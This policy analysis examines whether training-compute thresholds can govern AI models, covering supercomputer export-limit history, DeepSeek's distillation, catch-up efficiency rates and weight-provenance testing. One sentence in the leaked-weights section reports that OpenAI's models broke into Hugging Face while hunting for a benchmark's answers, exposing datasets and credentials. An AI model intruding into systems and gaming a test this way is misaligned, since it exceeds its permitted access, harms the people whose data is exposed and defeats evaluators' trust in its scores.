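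The moving threshold makes more sense for keeping a lead over other countries than for keeping a dangerous capability away from everyone who might misuse it. If someone published a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the bureau's threshold would rise, and closed models with the same ability would no longer be controlled. Controlling those models would do little good by then, but the bureau would never have controlled the open model either.

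### The earlier limits on supercomputers

The United States had already spent years raising a numerical threshold for computer exports. During the 1990s it controlled sales of computers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, sellers needed a licence to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer, or above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer, in a group of countries that included China and Russia.

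Ordinary computers soon reached the limit. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement for its Power Mac G4 desktop computer that joked about the US government classing it as a weapon. The White House announced a higher military limit of 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, then 12,500 in February 2000 and 28,000 that August, when it also ended the separate limit for civilian buyers. The limit rose to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002, which was 95 times what it had been six years earlier.

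Speed also became a poor measure of what a buyer could do. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the controls were ineffective because they were based on the speed of single computers. A buyer could link machines that were each below the limit and get more computing power than it allowed. The government switched to a different measure of speed in 2006, and the Bureau of Industry and Security still used it in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule reprinted an entry covering software for developing computers faster than 24 "weighted teraflops", or 24 trillion weighted operations a second.

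This history suggests that a fixed threshold in a fast-moving field needs frequent revision, and that the pressure to revise it comes largely from products already on sale. Tying the threshold to the best open model was a way to build that revision into the rule, so that the government would not have to make a new decision each time, as it had with supercomputers.

But the comparison is limited, because progress in AI gives reasons both to raise a compute threshold and to lower it. Better hardware lets more developers reach 10^26, which is an argument for raising the threshold, as happened with supercomputers. Better training methods let a model trained with less than 10^26 do what once took 10^26, which is an argument for lowering it. Pistillo and colleagues cite older estimates that improved methods are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a threshold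 meant to catch the same capability would have had to fall from 10^26 in January 2025 to about 2 × 10^25 by October 2026.

The bureau allowed only for increases in the compute threshold. That was reasonable for supercomputers, since a computer built in 1996 was no faster in 2002. It is riskier for AI models, because a threshold that never falls will miss increasingly capable models as training improves.

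### The withdrawal and what followed

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced on May 13, 2025 that the government was abandoning the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and, as Steptoe also reports, damaged diplomatic relations. Neither reason concerns whether compute is a good measure of what a model can do. Most of the rule was about chips, and its quotas treated friendly countries outside the group of 18 as places through which chips might be diverted.

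The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wouldn't enforce the rule while it worked on a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, another law firm's briefing, notes that the bureau promised a formal notice of repeal and a new rule but gave no timetable or content for the new rule. Fourteen months later, the rule's online Federal Register record still showed no repeal, but it linked to an item on the government's regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

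In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, which it isn't making public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources who had attended briefings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and leaves out open models. It doesn't replace the export control, because it governs testing rather than who may hold the weights. Its trigger is capability instead of compute, but Axios reports that it has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". Developers could work out before training whether a model would reach the 2025 rule's threshold of 10^26, but they can't be sure whether the new framework covers a model even after it is finished.

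## DeepSeek's models: efficient training and distillation

DeepSeek released two open-weight models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, that came close to the best American models on many tests. Both used far less training compute than the thresholds in European rules (10^25 FLOP) and American rules (10^26 FLOP). A developer can stay below a compute threshold by training more efficiently or by training on the outputs of a stronger model. DeepSeek did both and published enough detail to work out how much each method matters.

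### Strong models below the thresholds

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion work on any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so the standard formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware figures support this. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which works out to about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. That is a little slower than Meta's chips ran when training Llama 3.1 405B.

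DeepSeek made R1 by training the same base model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Scher and colleagues estimate R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half of the EU's threshold and 4 percent of the 10^26 used in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers.

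The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs to fix. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports and ran the other tests itself.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
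|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Not published | 9.3 | 49.9 | 38.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Not published | 16.0 | 65.0 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 39.2 | 59.1 | 42.0 |
| OpenAI o1 (December 2024) | Not published | 79.2 | 75.7 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 49.2 |

Some of the test questions may have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek removed passages that matched them word for word but admits this method can't catch paraphrases. On the 2025 edition of AIME, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75 percent of the problems and o1 solved 80 percent, so leaked questions don't explain most of R1's score.

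DeepSeek also reports that V3 beat every other open model on GPQA, including Llama 3.1 405B, which took more than eleven times as much compute to train. A possession limit set at 10^25 FLOP would have covered Llama but not V3.

The step from V3 to R1 is an even harder case for a compute threshold, because it roughly doubled the AIME score with about 5 percent more chip time. V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, and the reasoning training for R1 took another 147,000, including the work on an experimental predecessor.

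American developers have moved in the same direction. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, because OpenAI focused more on post-training a smaller model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) cites an Epoch estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, though OpenAI hasn't published a figure. If the estimate is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, was below the 10^26 threshold, and a rule that ranked the two models by compute would have treated GPT-4.5 more strictly even though it was the weaker model.

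### How fast the required compute falls

Comparing V3 with GPT-4 gives a rough estimate of how quickly training has become more efficient. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and Rahman's table lists its training compute as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, again an Epoch estimate. V3 used 6.4 times less. If V3 had only matched GPT-4, the compute needed for that level of capability would have fallen by a factor of about 2.9 a year. V3 did as well as GPT-4o, a later and better model, so the real fall was probably faster.

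Catch-up progress is how much less compute it takes each year to reach a capability level that some developer has already reached. Published estimates range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year. This is the rate that matters for a possession limit, because it determines how soon other developers can make their own version of a dangerous model without crossing the compute threshold.

The lowest and most often cited estimate is that the compute needed for a given accuracy fell by about a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues (2024) reached it by comparing how well language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted standard texts. Their data covers only pre-training, so it excludes the kind of training that turned V3's base model into R1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and others, put results from many tests on a single scale of capability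 and estimated a yearly reduction of about a factor of six.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. The paper picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with the least compute known at the time, and fits a line through them. A slope of 1.22 on a logarithmic scale means the compute required fell by a factor of 10^1.22, or about 17, each year. Depending on the analysis, the annual reduction is between 16-fold and 60-fold.

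Critics in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* consider this estimate too high. Developers have had more time to tune recent models to well-known tests, and more of the test questions are now in training data. Both would make a small new model look closer to a large old one than it is. Recent models also often write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is instead used to run the model. Even so, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed that a factor of three is too low for catch-up progress.

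Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes a position between the two camps. Almost all the evidence suggests that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. Epoch also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data rather than new algorithms. Better data can include text written by stronger models, in which case some of what these studies count as efficiency is distillation.

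### How long a margin lasts

Suppose that the first model able to cause some serious harm takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and that governments have set the threshold at 10^24 to be safe. That gives them a hundredfold margin. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, the margin lasts for:

t = ln(100) ÷ ln(r) years

| Yearly fall in compute required | Time until a hundredfold margin is gone | Where a 10^24 threshold must be after one year to keep the margin |
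|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 × 10^22 |

At the slowest rate, a government would have time to negotiate a new threshold every year or two. At the fastest, the ban threshold in the MIRI draft would have to fall within a year almost to 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the draft now allows training with approval and monitoring. After two years, the threshold would be 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in about eight days. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible around that point, when one consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

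These rates apply when developers are free to experiment, and they might be lower under a strict treaty. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for large training runs by a factor of 10 to 50. Researchers limited to small runs could overlook an improvement like that, and the MIRI draft would also restrict research into better methods. A possession limit alone would restrict neither the size of training runs nor this research. If it applied only to finished models, developers could keep looking for ways to train new ones with less compute.

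### Teaching smaller models to reason

DeepSeek's distillation experiment shows how little compute it can take to pass an existing capability to another model. Guo and colleagues had an intermediate version of R1 answer a large set of problems several times each. They kept only the correct, readable answers, which left about 600,000 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. They added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. Then they trained six existing open models on the whole set, going through it two or three times. Four were Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and two were Llama models from Meta.

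The set has 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Three passes make 12.9 billion. For the student with 32 billion parameters, the compute was therefore:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.29 × 10^10) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

With two passes, the training compute would be 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The MIRI draft requires approval for training above 10^22 FLOP and bans post-training above 10^23, so this student used at most a quarter of the approval threshold and a fortieth of the post-training limit. Sixteen H100s running as fast as Meta's did could finish the training in three to five days. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumes for its own chips, that would cost a few thousand dollars.

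| Model | Compute for distillation, three passes (FLOP) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^20 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 5.4 × 10^20 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 6.2 × 10^20 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 1.1 × 10^21 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
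| Qwen student, 32 billion | 2.5 × 10^21 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 5.4 × 10^21 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, the teacher | | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Training on R1's solutions worked much better than reinforcement learning alone, at least for a 32-billion-parameter model. The DeepSeek team tested this by taking the base model it had used for distillation and training it with reinforcement learning instead. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempted answers in each, so the model generated over five million answers. It scored 47.0 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled model, and 40.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 57.2 percent. The gap was smaller on GPQA, where it scored 55.0 percent and the distilled model scored 62.1 percent.

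In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere then found that far fewer examples could be enough. They picked 1,000 difficult and varied questions, collected worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. If the chips ran as fast as Meta's, that is at most about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 percent to 50 percent, and then to 56.7 percent when the researchers extended its reasoning.

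The Qwen model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and the thousand examples seem mainly to have taught it to use that training. The result therefore doesn't show that a thousand examples could teach a model any skill. The DeepSeek students were also strong models before they were trained on R1's outputs. Alibaba reports training its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter base took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than V3. In total, the largest Qwen student used about as much compute as its teacher.

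The Llama student with 8 billion parameters is a better example of a capable small model that falls below a compute threshold. Meta used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train its base model on about 15 trillion tokens, and distillation added less than 0.1% to that. The total is below even the 10^24 FLOP threshold in the two draft treaties, yet the student solved five times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o.

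### Distillation between rivals

DeepSeek distilled its own model, but if developers can also distil a competitor's closed model by sending it prompts, keeping the weights secure gives less protection than it seems to. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to train on the outputs of OpenAI's models and was hiding where its requests came from. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said they had concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning.

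Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The DeepSeek figure is less than a fifth of the set used to train R1's students, so it can't account for much of a large model's general ability. But it is 150 times the size of the s1 set, which is more than enough to pass on a particular skill. These are Anthropic's own counts of what the accounts requested, and they don't show which models were trained on the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse.

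DeepSeek had already given a partial answer in the R1 paper. Guo and colleagues write that the pre-training data for V3's base model came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly, but say that they didn't include such material on purpose. This answer covers only the pre-training of one older model, not the 2026 allegations. But it does point to a difficulty for any rule on distillation, because the web is now so full of AI-written text that almost every new model learns to some extent from earlier ones.

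### Whether students stay below their teachers

The evidence mostly suggests that distilled models are weaker than their teachers, which might make distillation seem a minor problem. None of the six models distilled from R1 matched it on AIME, GPQA or LiveCodeBench, and s1 scored 56.7 on AIME, slightly below its Gemini teacher. Guo and colleagues conclude that going beyond the current frontier may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

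Small students also tend to be narrow. The one with 1.5 billion parameters got three times GPT-4o's score on AIME but did much worse on science questions and about half as well on programming. Anyone who judged it by mathematics alone would badly overrate it. The published experiments mostly involve problems whose answers are easy to check, which let DeepSeek filter out wrong ones. It's less clear how well distillation would work for a skill like planning a laboratory procedure, where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

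DeepSeek gave its student models no reinforcement learning after distillation because it wanted to demonstrate the effect of distillation alone, although it says reinforcement learning could have improved them substantially. Their scores therefore probably understate what such models could achieve with further training. A student can also learn from more than one teacher, as DeepSeek's V4 did.

A possession limit is meant to cover models that can do a certain kind of harm, whether or not they are the best available. A student at 90 percent of its teacher's level may be safe if the teacher is only just dangerous, but it can still be dangerous if the teacher is far past that point. The second case becomes more likely as frontier models keep improving.

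### Extending a compute threshold to students

To account for distillation, a compute threshold could add the teacher's compute to the student's, as the US export control on model weights would have done. That rule would not have covered any of R1's six students, because R1's weights are public. Even if the weights had been secret, the rule would not have covered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, because only about 0.07 percent of its training operations used data from R1, far below the rule's 10 percent threshold.

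If the 10 percent condition were dropped, the teacher's compute would count toward the students' totals. A 32-billion-parameter student of GPT-5 would then count as about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold. But without some minimum share, the compute of OpenAI's models would also count toward any model trained on web pages that quote ChatGPT, including V3. Any minimum high enough to exclude accidental learning from the web could also exclude s1, whose thousand examples were a tiny part of its training. Counting the teacher's compute works best against a developer who puts most of the effort into a secret teacher and then uses it to generate a very large amount of data.

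The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, explicitly covered distilled models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, and to any student distilled from one of them if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. This avoids having to add up FLOP across two companies. But R1 was too small to count as a covered teacher, and the cost condition would exempt most students anyway. Distilling the 32-billion-parameter student cost thousands of dollars. Including its base model would bring the total to somewhere near $5 million at V3's prices, so whether the student met the cost condition would depend on whether its developer had to count training that another company had paid for.

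The legislature rewrote much of the act in 2026, before it takes effect in January 2027. The original clause has a further weakness as a template for a possession limit, because applying it requires knowing which model a student was distilled from. DeepSeek put "Distill" in the names of R1's students, but anyone can rename a file, and the weights contain no label identifying the teacher.

The remaining option is to lower the threshold. A government would have to set it below 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to cover the Llama student with 8 billion parameters. That would also cover the ordinary Llama model the student started from, because their training compute differs by less than 0.1%, too little for a threshold on total compute to separate them in practice. A separate threshold for post-training compute could separate them, but it would have to be around 10^20 FLOP to cover R1's students and under 10^19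 to be sure of covering s1. At that level, a hospital might need permission to adapt an open model to summarise its patients' notes.

A capability test avoids this problem because it measures what a model can do, regardless of how the model learned to do it. Muennighoff and colleagues' base model and its student had almost identical training compute, but 30 competition problems were enough to tell them apart.

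### Capability added after training

An exact count of the compute that went into a model and all its teachers would still leave out the compute used to run it. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, about two operations per active parameter, so it can do more if it writes out its reasoning before answering than if it answers at once. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, which lets the model store intermediate results, detect a mistake and try another approach.

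Guo and colleagues measured this on problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8 percent of them. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason in this way, wrote 711 tokens on average and solved 24.7 percent. An average R1 solution takes roughly:

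2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 8,793 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP

That is less than a billionth of the compute used to train R1. None of it counts as training compute, however long the model's reasoning is.

The holder can also run the model many times. R1 solves 79.8 percent of AIME problems on a single attempt. If it makes 64 attempts and gives the most common answer, it solves 86.7 percent, and at least one of the 64 attempts is right for 90 percent of the problems. This last figure is the relevant one for some kinds of misuse, such as breaking into a computer network, where a criminal can try every attack the model suggests and needs only one to work.

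Extra running time helps some models more than others. GPT-4o's score on AIME rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent with 64 attempts and a majority vote, because its separate attempts couldn't build on one another and it had little ability to correct itself. R1 gains much more because reinforcement learning taught it to use the time. The s1 paper reports a similar effect from having software add the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, after which the model often went on to check its work.

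Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, but a trade-off of that size would cancel a hundredfold margin without any improvement in training methods. Ansari also finds that the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary approach do not address compute used to run models.

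Barnett points out that if a model needs a great deal of running time to become dangerous, only large data centres could supply it, and governments might already be monitoring those. That would give some protection against a person with a downloaded model and sixteen chips, but not if the model needed only a few dozen attempts, as R1 does on AIME.

Adding running time to a compute threshold wouldn't work well for possession, because nobody knows in advance how long the holder will run the model. An unchanged file could become illegal to possess just because its holder kept running it. A capability test can take running time into account, but the testers have to choose how much to allow. For example, if the test's threshold were 85 percent on AIME, R1 would fall below it with one attempt per problem and exceed it with 64.

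## Leaked and copied weights with no training record

DeepSeek publishes the figures needed to estimate its models' training compute, but a leaked or stolen model may come with a made-up name and no training record. Copying a model involves no training, so a limit on training doesn't cover whoever copied it. A possession limit set in training compute would still apply, because a copy of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has the same training compute as the original. To enforce that limit, though, an inspector has to prove which model the file is a copy of.

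### Two leaks from 2023 and 2024

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers it approved case by case. In early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through file-sharing networks. Nellis (2023) reported for Reuters that Meta said it would keep releasing models to approved researchers. Meta did not deny the leak to Vice, but it refused to tell The Verge whether the files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a researcher, independently compared the leaked version with the official one and found that they matched.

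An unaltered copy is easy to identify if someone has the original. A program can compare the two files' hashes, which are short codes that depend on every byte of a file and are the same for identical files. The comparison no longer identifies the copy if the holder changes even one weight.

An inspector who has identified a file as LLaMA can calculate its training compute from what Meta published. Meta trained the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a little over half the level at which Miotti's treaty would ban possession.

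The second leak was harder to identify. In late January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to VentureBeat, the model used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, it came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark, and people guessed that "Miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". (Quantising a model means storing its weights in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper chips.) These clues didn't prove that the model was Mistral's, since anyone can copy a prompt format or choose a suggestive name.

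Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, ended the speculation on January 31 by posting that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked a quantised copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2 (TechBriefly, 2024). He added that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model. An inspector can make little use of a watermark unless the developer explains what to look for.

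Mensch's post settled where Miqu came from but not how much compute went into it. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If a rule counts that as well as Mistral's own training, Miqu passes 10^24 FLOP only if Mistral trained it on more than this many tokens:

(1.6 × 10^23) ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 3.8 × 10^11

That is 380 billion tokens, and Mensch gave no figure. Under Miotti's treaty, people who had downloaded Miqu would still not have known whether they were breaking the law, even after its developer publicly identified it.

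Miqu leaked through someone at a company that Mistral had trusted with the file. A theft of frontier weights by outsiders would matter more, but the International AI Safety Report 2026 identified no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. In late 2026 Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, called it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to a benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that Hugging Face said the breach had exposed datasets and user credentials.

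### What an inspector can read from the file

Many developers distribute weights as safetensors files, each of which opens with a header listing the name, dimensions and number format of every block of weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that reads these headers over the internet without downloading the whole model. Adding up the sizes of the blocks gives the parameter count, and their names and dimensions show most of the architecture, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. For a mixture of experts, the number of active parameters also depends on a setting that developers usually put in a separate file, which may be missing.

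The number format depends on how the holder stores the model, so it doesn't show how the developer trained it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and 35 gigabytes at half a byte. An inspector therefore has to count the parameters, because an estimate based on file size could be wrong by a factor of four.

The number of training tokens appears nowhere in the weights, so the inspector can only assume a plausible range. For a file with 70 billion parameters, all active for every token, the standard formula gives:

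| Assumed training tokens | A model trained on about that many | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | Llama 2 | 8.4 × 10^23 | No | No |
| 15 trillion | Llama 3.1 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 33 trillion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

The architecture can narrow this range. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, so a file with the larger vocabulary is more likely to be the later model. But developers copy one another's designs. Bin Adil and Aamir include OpenLLaMA among their test cases because it has the same dimensions as Llama, but its developers trained it independently.

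A regulator could write an assumed token count into the rule for models with no training record. If inspectors assumed 33 trillion tokens whenever the holder couldn't prove otherwise, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover every file of unknown origin with more than about 50 billion active parameters. That would include a renamed copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained with less than a tenth of that compute. If they assumed 2 trillion, no file of that size would reach even 10^24 FLOP. Either assumption would in practice make the rule a limit on parameter count.

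### Comparing weights with a known model

The alternative is to work out which known model the file came from. When two developers train models separately, each model starts from its own random weights, and the finished weights remain unrelated. A developer who starts from another developer's finished model usually changes the weights too little to erase the resemblance. A provenance test measures how similar two models are and compares the result with the similarity between models known to be unrelated.

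In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) checked that this kind of test detects shared weights and not shared training data. They trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. The test linked only the models with the same starting weights, and showed no significant match between models that shared only their training data.

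On June 30, 2025, Huawei released an open-weight model called Pangu Pro MoE. Within days, a group called HonestAGI publicly claimed that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's evidence, which comes from a provenance test based on attention weights. Attention is the part of a language model that relates words in a text to one another, and it uses four matrices of weights in each layer. The group calculated the standard deviation of each matrix, a measure of how spread out its weights are. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model, and the group measured how closely the curves of two models correlate.

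The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also tried the method on models with a documented parent. One was a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made by expanding an ordinary Qwen model, the same process HonestAGI accused Huawei of using. Its curves still resembled its parent's.

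Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on July 5. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025) quotes the lab as saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab did say it referred to other open-source code for Pangu. Using the same code wouldn't by itself give two models the same weights.

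The correlation is good evidence but not conclusive. The curves summarise whole matrices rather than comparing individual weights, and Yoon and colleagues say that they also reflect a model's architecture. Correlations within the Qwen family, whose models share a developer and many methods, ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and the Pangu figure is only slightly above that range. The dispute is unresolved. The repository containing the analysis was later taken offline, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. A February 2026 version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper still lists Pangu among models of "unclear origin".

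A compute threshold might give the same result whether or not Huawei built Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei says that Pangu has 16 billion active parameters, and Yoon and colleagues cite its claim of 13 trillion training tokens, though elsewhere they give 15 trillion. The lower count gives about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen2.5-14B took about 1.6 × 10^24, so if Huawei did start from it, the combined total is about 2.8 × 10^24. With or without Qwen's compute, Pangu is above the thresholds in the two draft treaties and below the EU's. An inspector would need to resolve the dispute only if the threshold lay between 1.2 × 10^24 and 2.8 × 10^24.

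### How often the tests are wrong

Zhang and Goldstein's method gives an explicit probability that a match is a coincidence. Every language model has a table with a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The test finds the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's. If the models are unrelated, the rotation looks random. If one came from the other, each column of the first table lines up with a single column of the second. A score c measures how well the columns line up. Its maximum is n, the number of columns, and for a given pairing of columns in unrelated models it is close to zero. Because the test searches through every possible pairing for the best one, the formula has to correct for that many chances of a lucky match:

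p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

In one experiment, researchers gave a small Qwen model a new vocabulary and trained it on another 12 billion tokens. With 896 columns there are 896! possible pairings, so a score has to exceed about 102 to be evidence that two models are related. The retrained model scored 325.9 against the original, so the probability of a coincidence is about 10^−20,806.

A number this small rules out chance but not human error, such as an inspector comparing the file with a mislabelled reference model. Two models will also test as related if they started from the same random weights, even if neither developer copied the other's finished model.

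Zhang and Goldstein also compared five methods on a benchmark of models with known origins. Their own method made no mistakes. The HonestAGI method found 99.2 percent of derived models while wrongly flagging 1 percent of unrelated ones, which makes its Pangu result harder to dismiss. At the same false-positive rate, the weakest of the five found only 37 percent.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool correctly named the parent of all 13 derived models they scored, and it made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. They read this as "no errors at this scale". If the comparisons were independent, no errors in 107 would still be consistent with a true false-match rate of nearly 3 percent. Even a rate of 1 percent would be a problem for an inspector who compares each file with many known models. The tool's database contains 37, and the chance of at least one false match would be:

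1 − 0.99^37 ≈ 31 percent

Tests can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, a procedure that lists possible parents and guarantees, at a confidence level chosen in advance, that the list includes all the true ones. But if some models on the list are above the compute threshold and others are below it, the inspector still doesn't know whether the file is legal.

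Inspectors who can't get a model's weights can compare its answers with those of a suspected parent model on the same prompts. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tried this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their test identified 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were derived. So five to ten of every hundred holders flagged would be innocent. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding whom to investigate, but it is far too high to justify a ban.

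### Fine-tuned, merged and distilled copies

Comparing weights works well for detecting a copied model, even after someone has compressed it or trained it further. Bin Adil and Aamir compared the original Mistral 7B with a copy quantised to about four bits per weight. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and close to 0 for unrelated lists. The copy scored 0.998, while an unrelated model with the same dimensions scored 0.003. Zhang and Goldstein's test linked DeepSeek-V3.1 to the earlier model that DeepSeek had trained further to make it, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 8-billion-parameter one that Meta had cut down to produce it.

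Output comparisons are less reliable after heavy post-training. Nvidia documents that it built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3. But *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which compares models by the first token of their answers, found that the Nemotron model's outputs were closer to those of Qwen's models than to those of any Llama model.

Even a correct match may not give the inspector a compute figure. Zhang and Goldstein's test shows that models are related but can't determine which of two relatives a third model is closer to. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when a file matches two versions of Mistral 7B about equally well. If a developer makes a later version by training an earlier one further, the later version has the higher total training compute, and a threshold could fall between the two totals.

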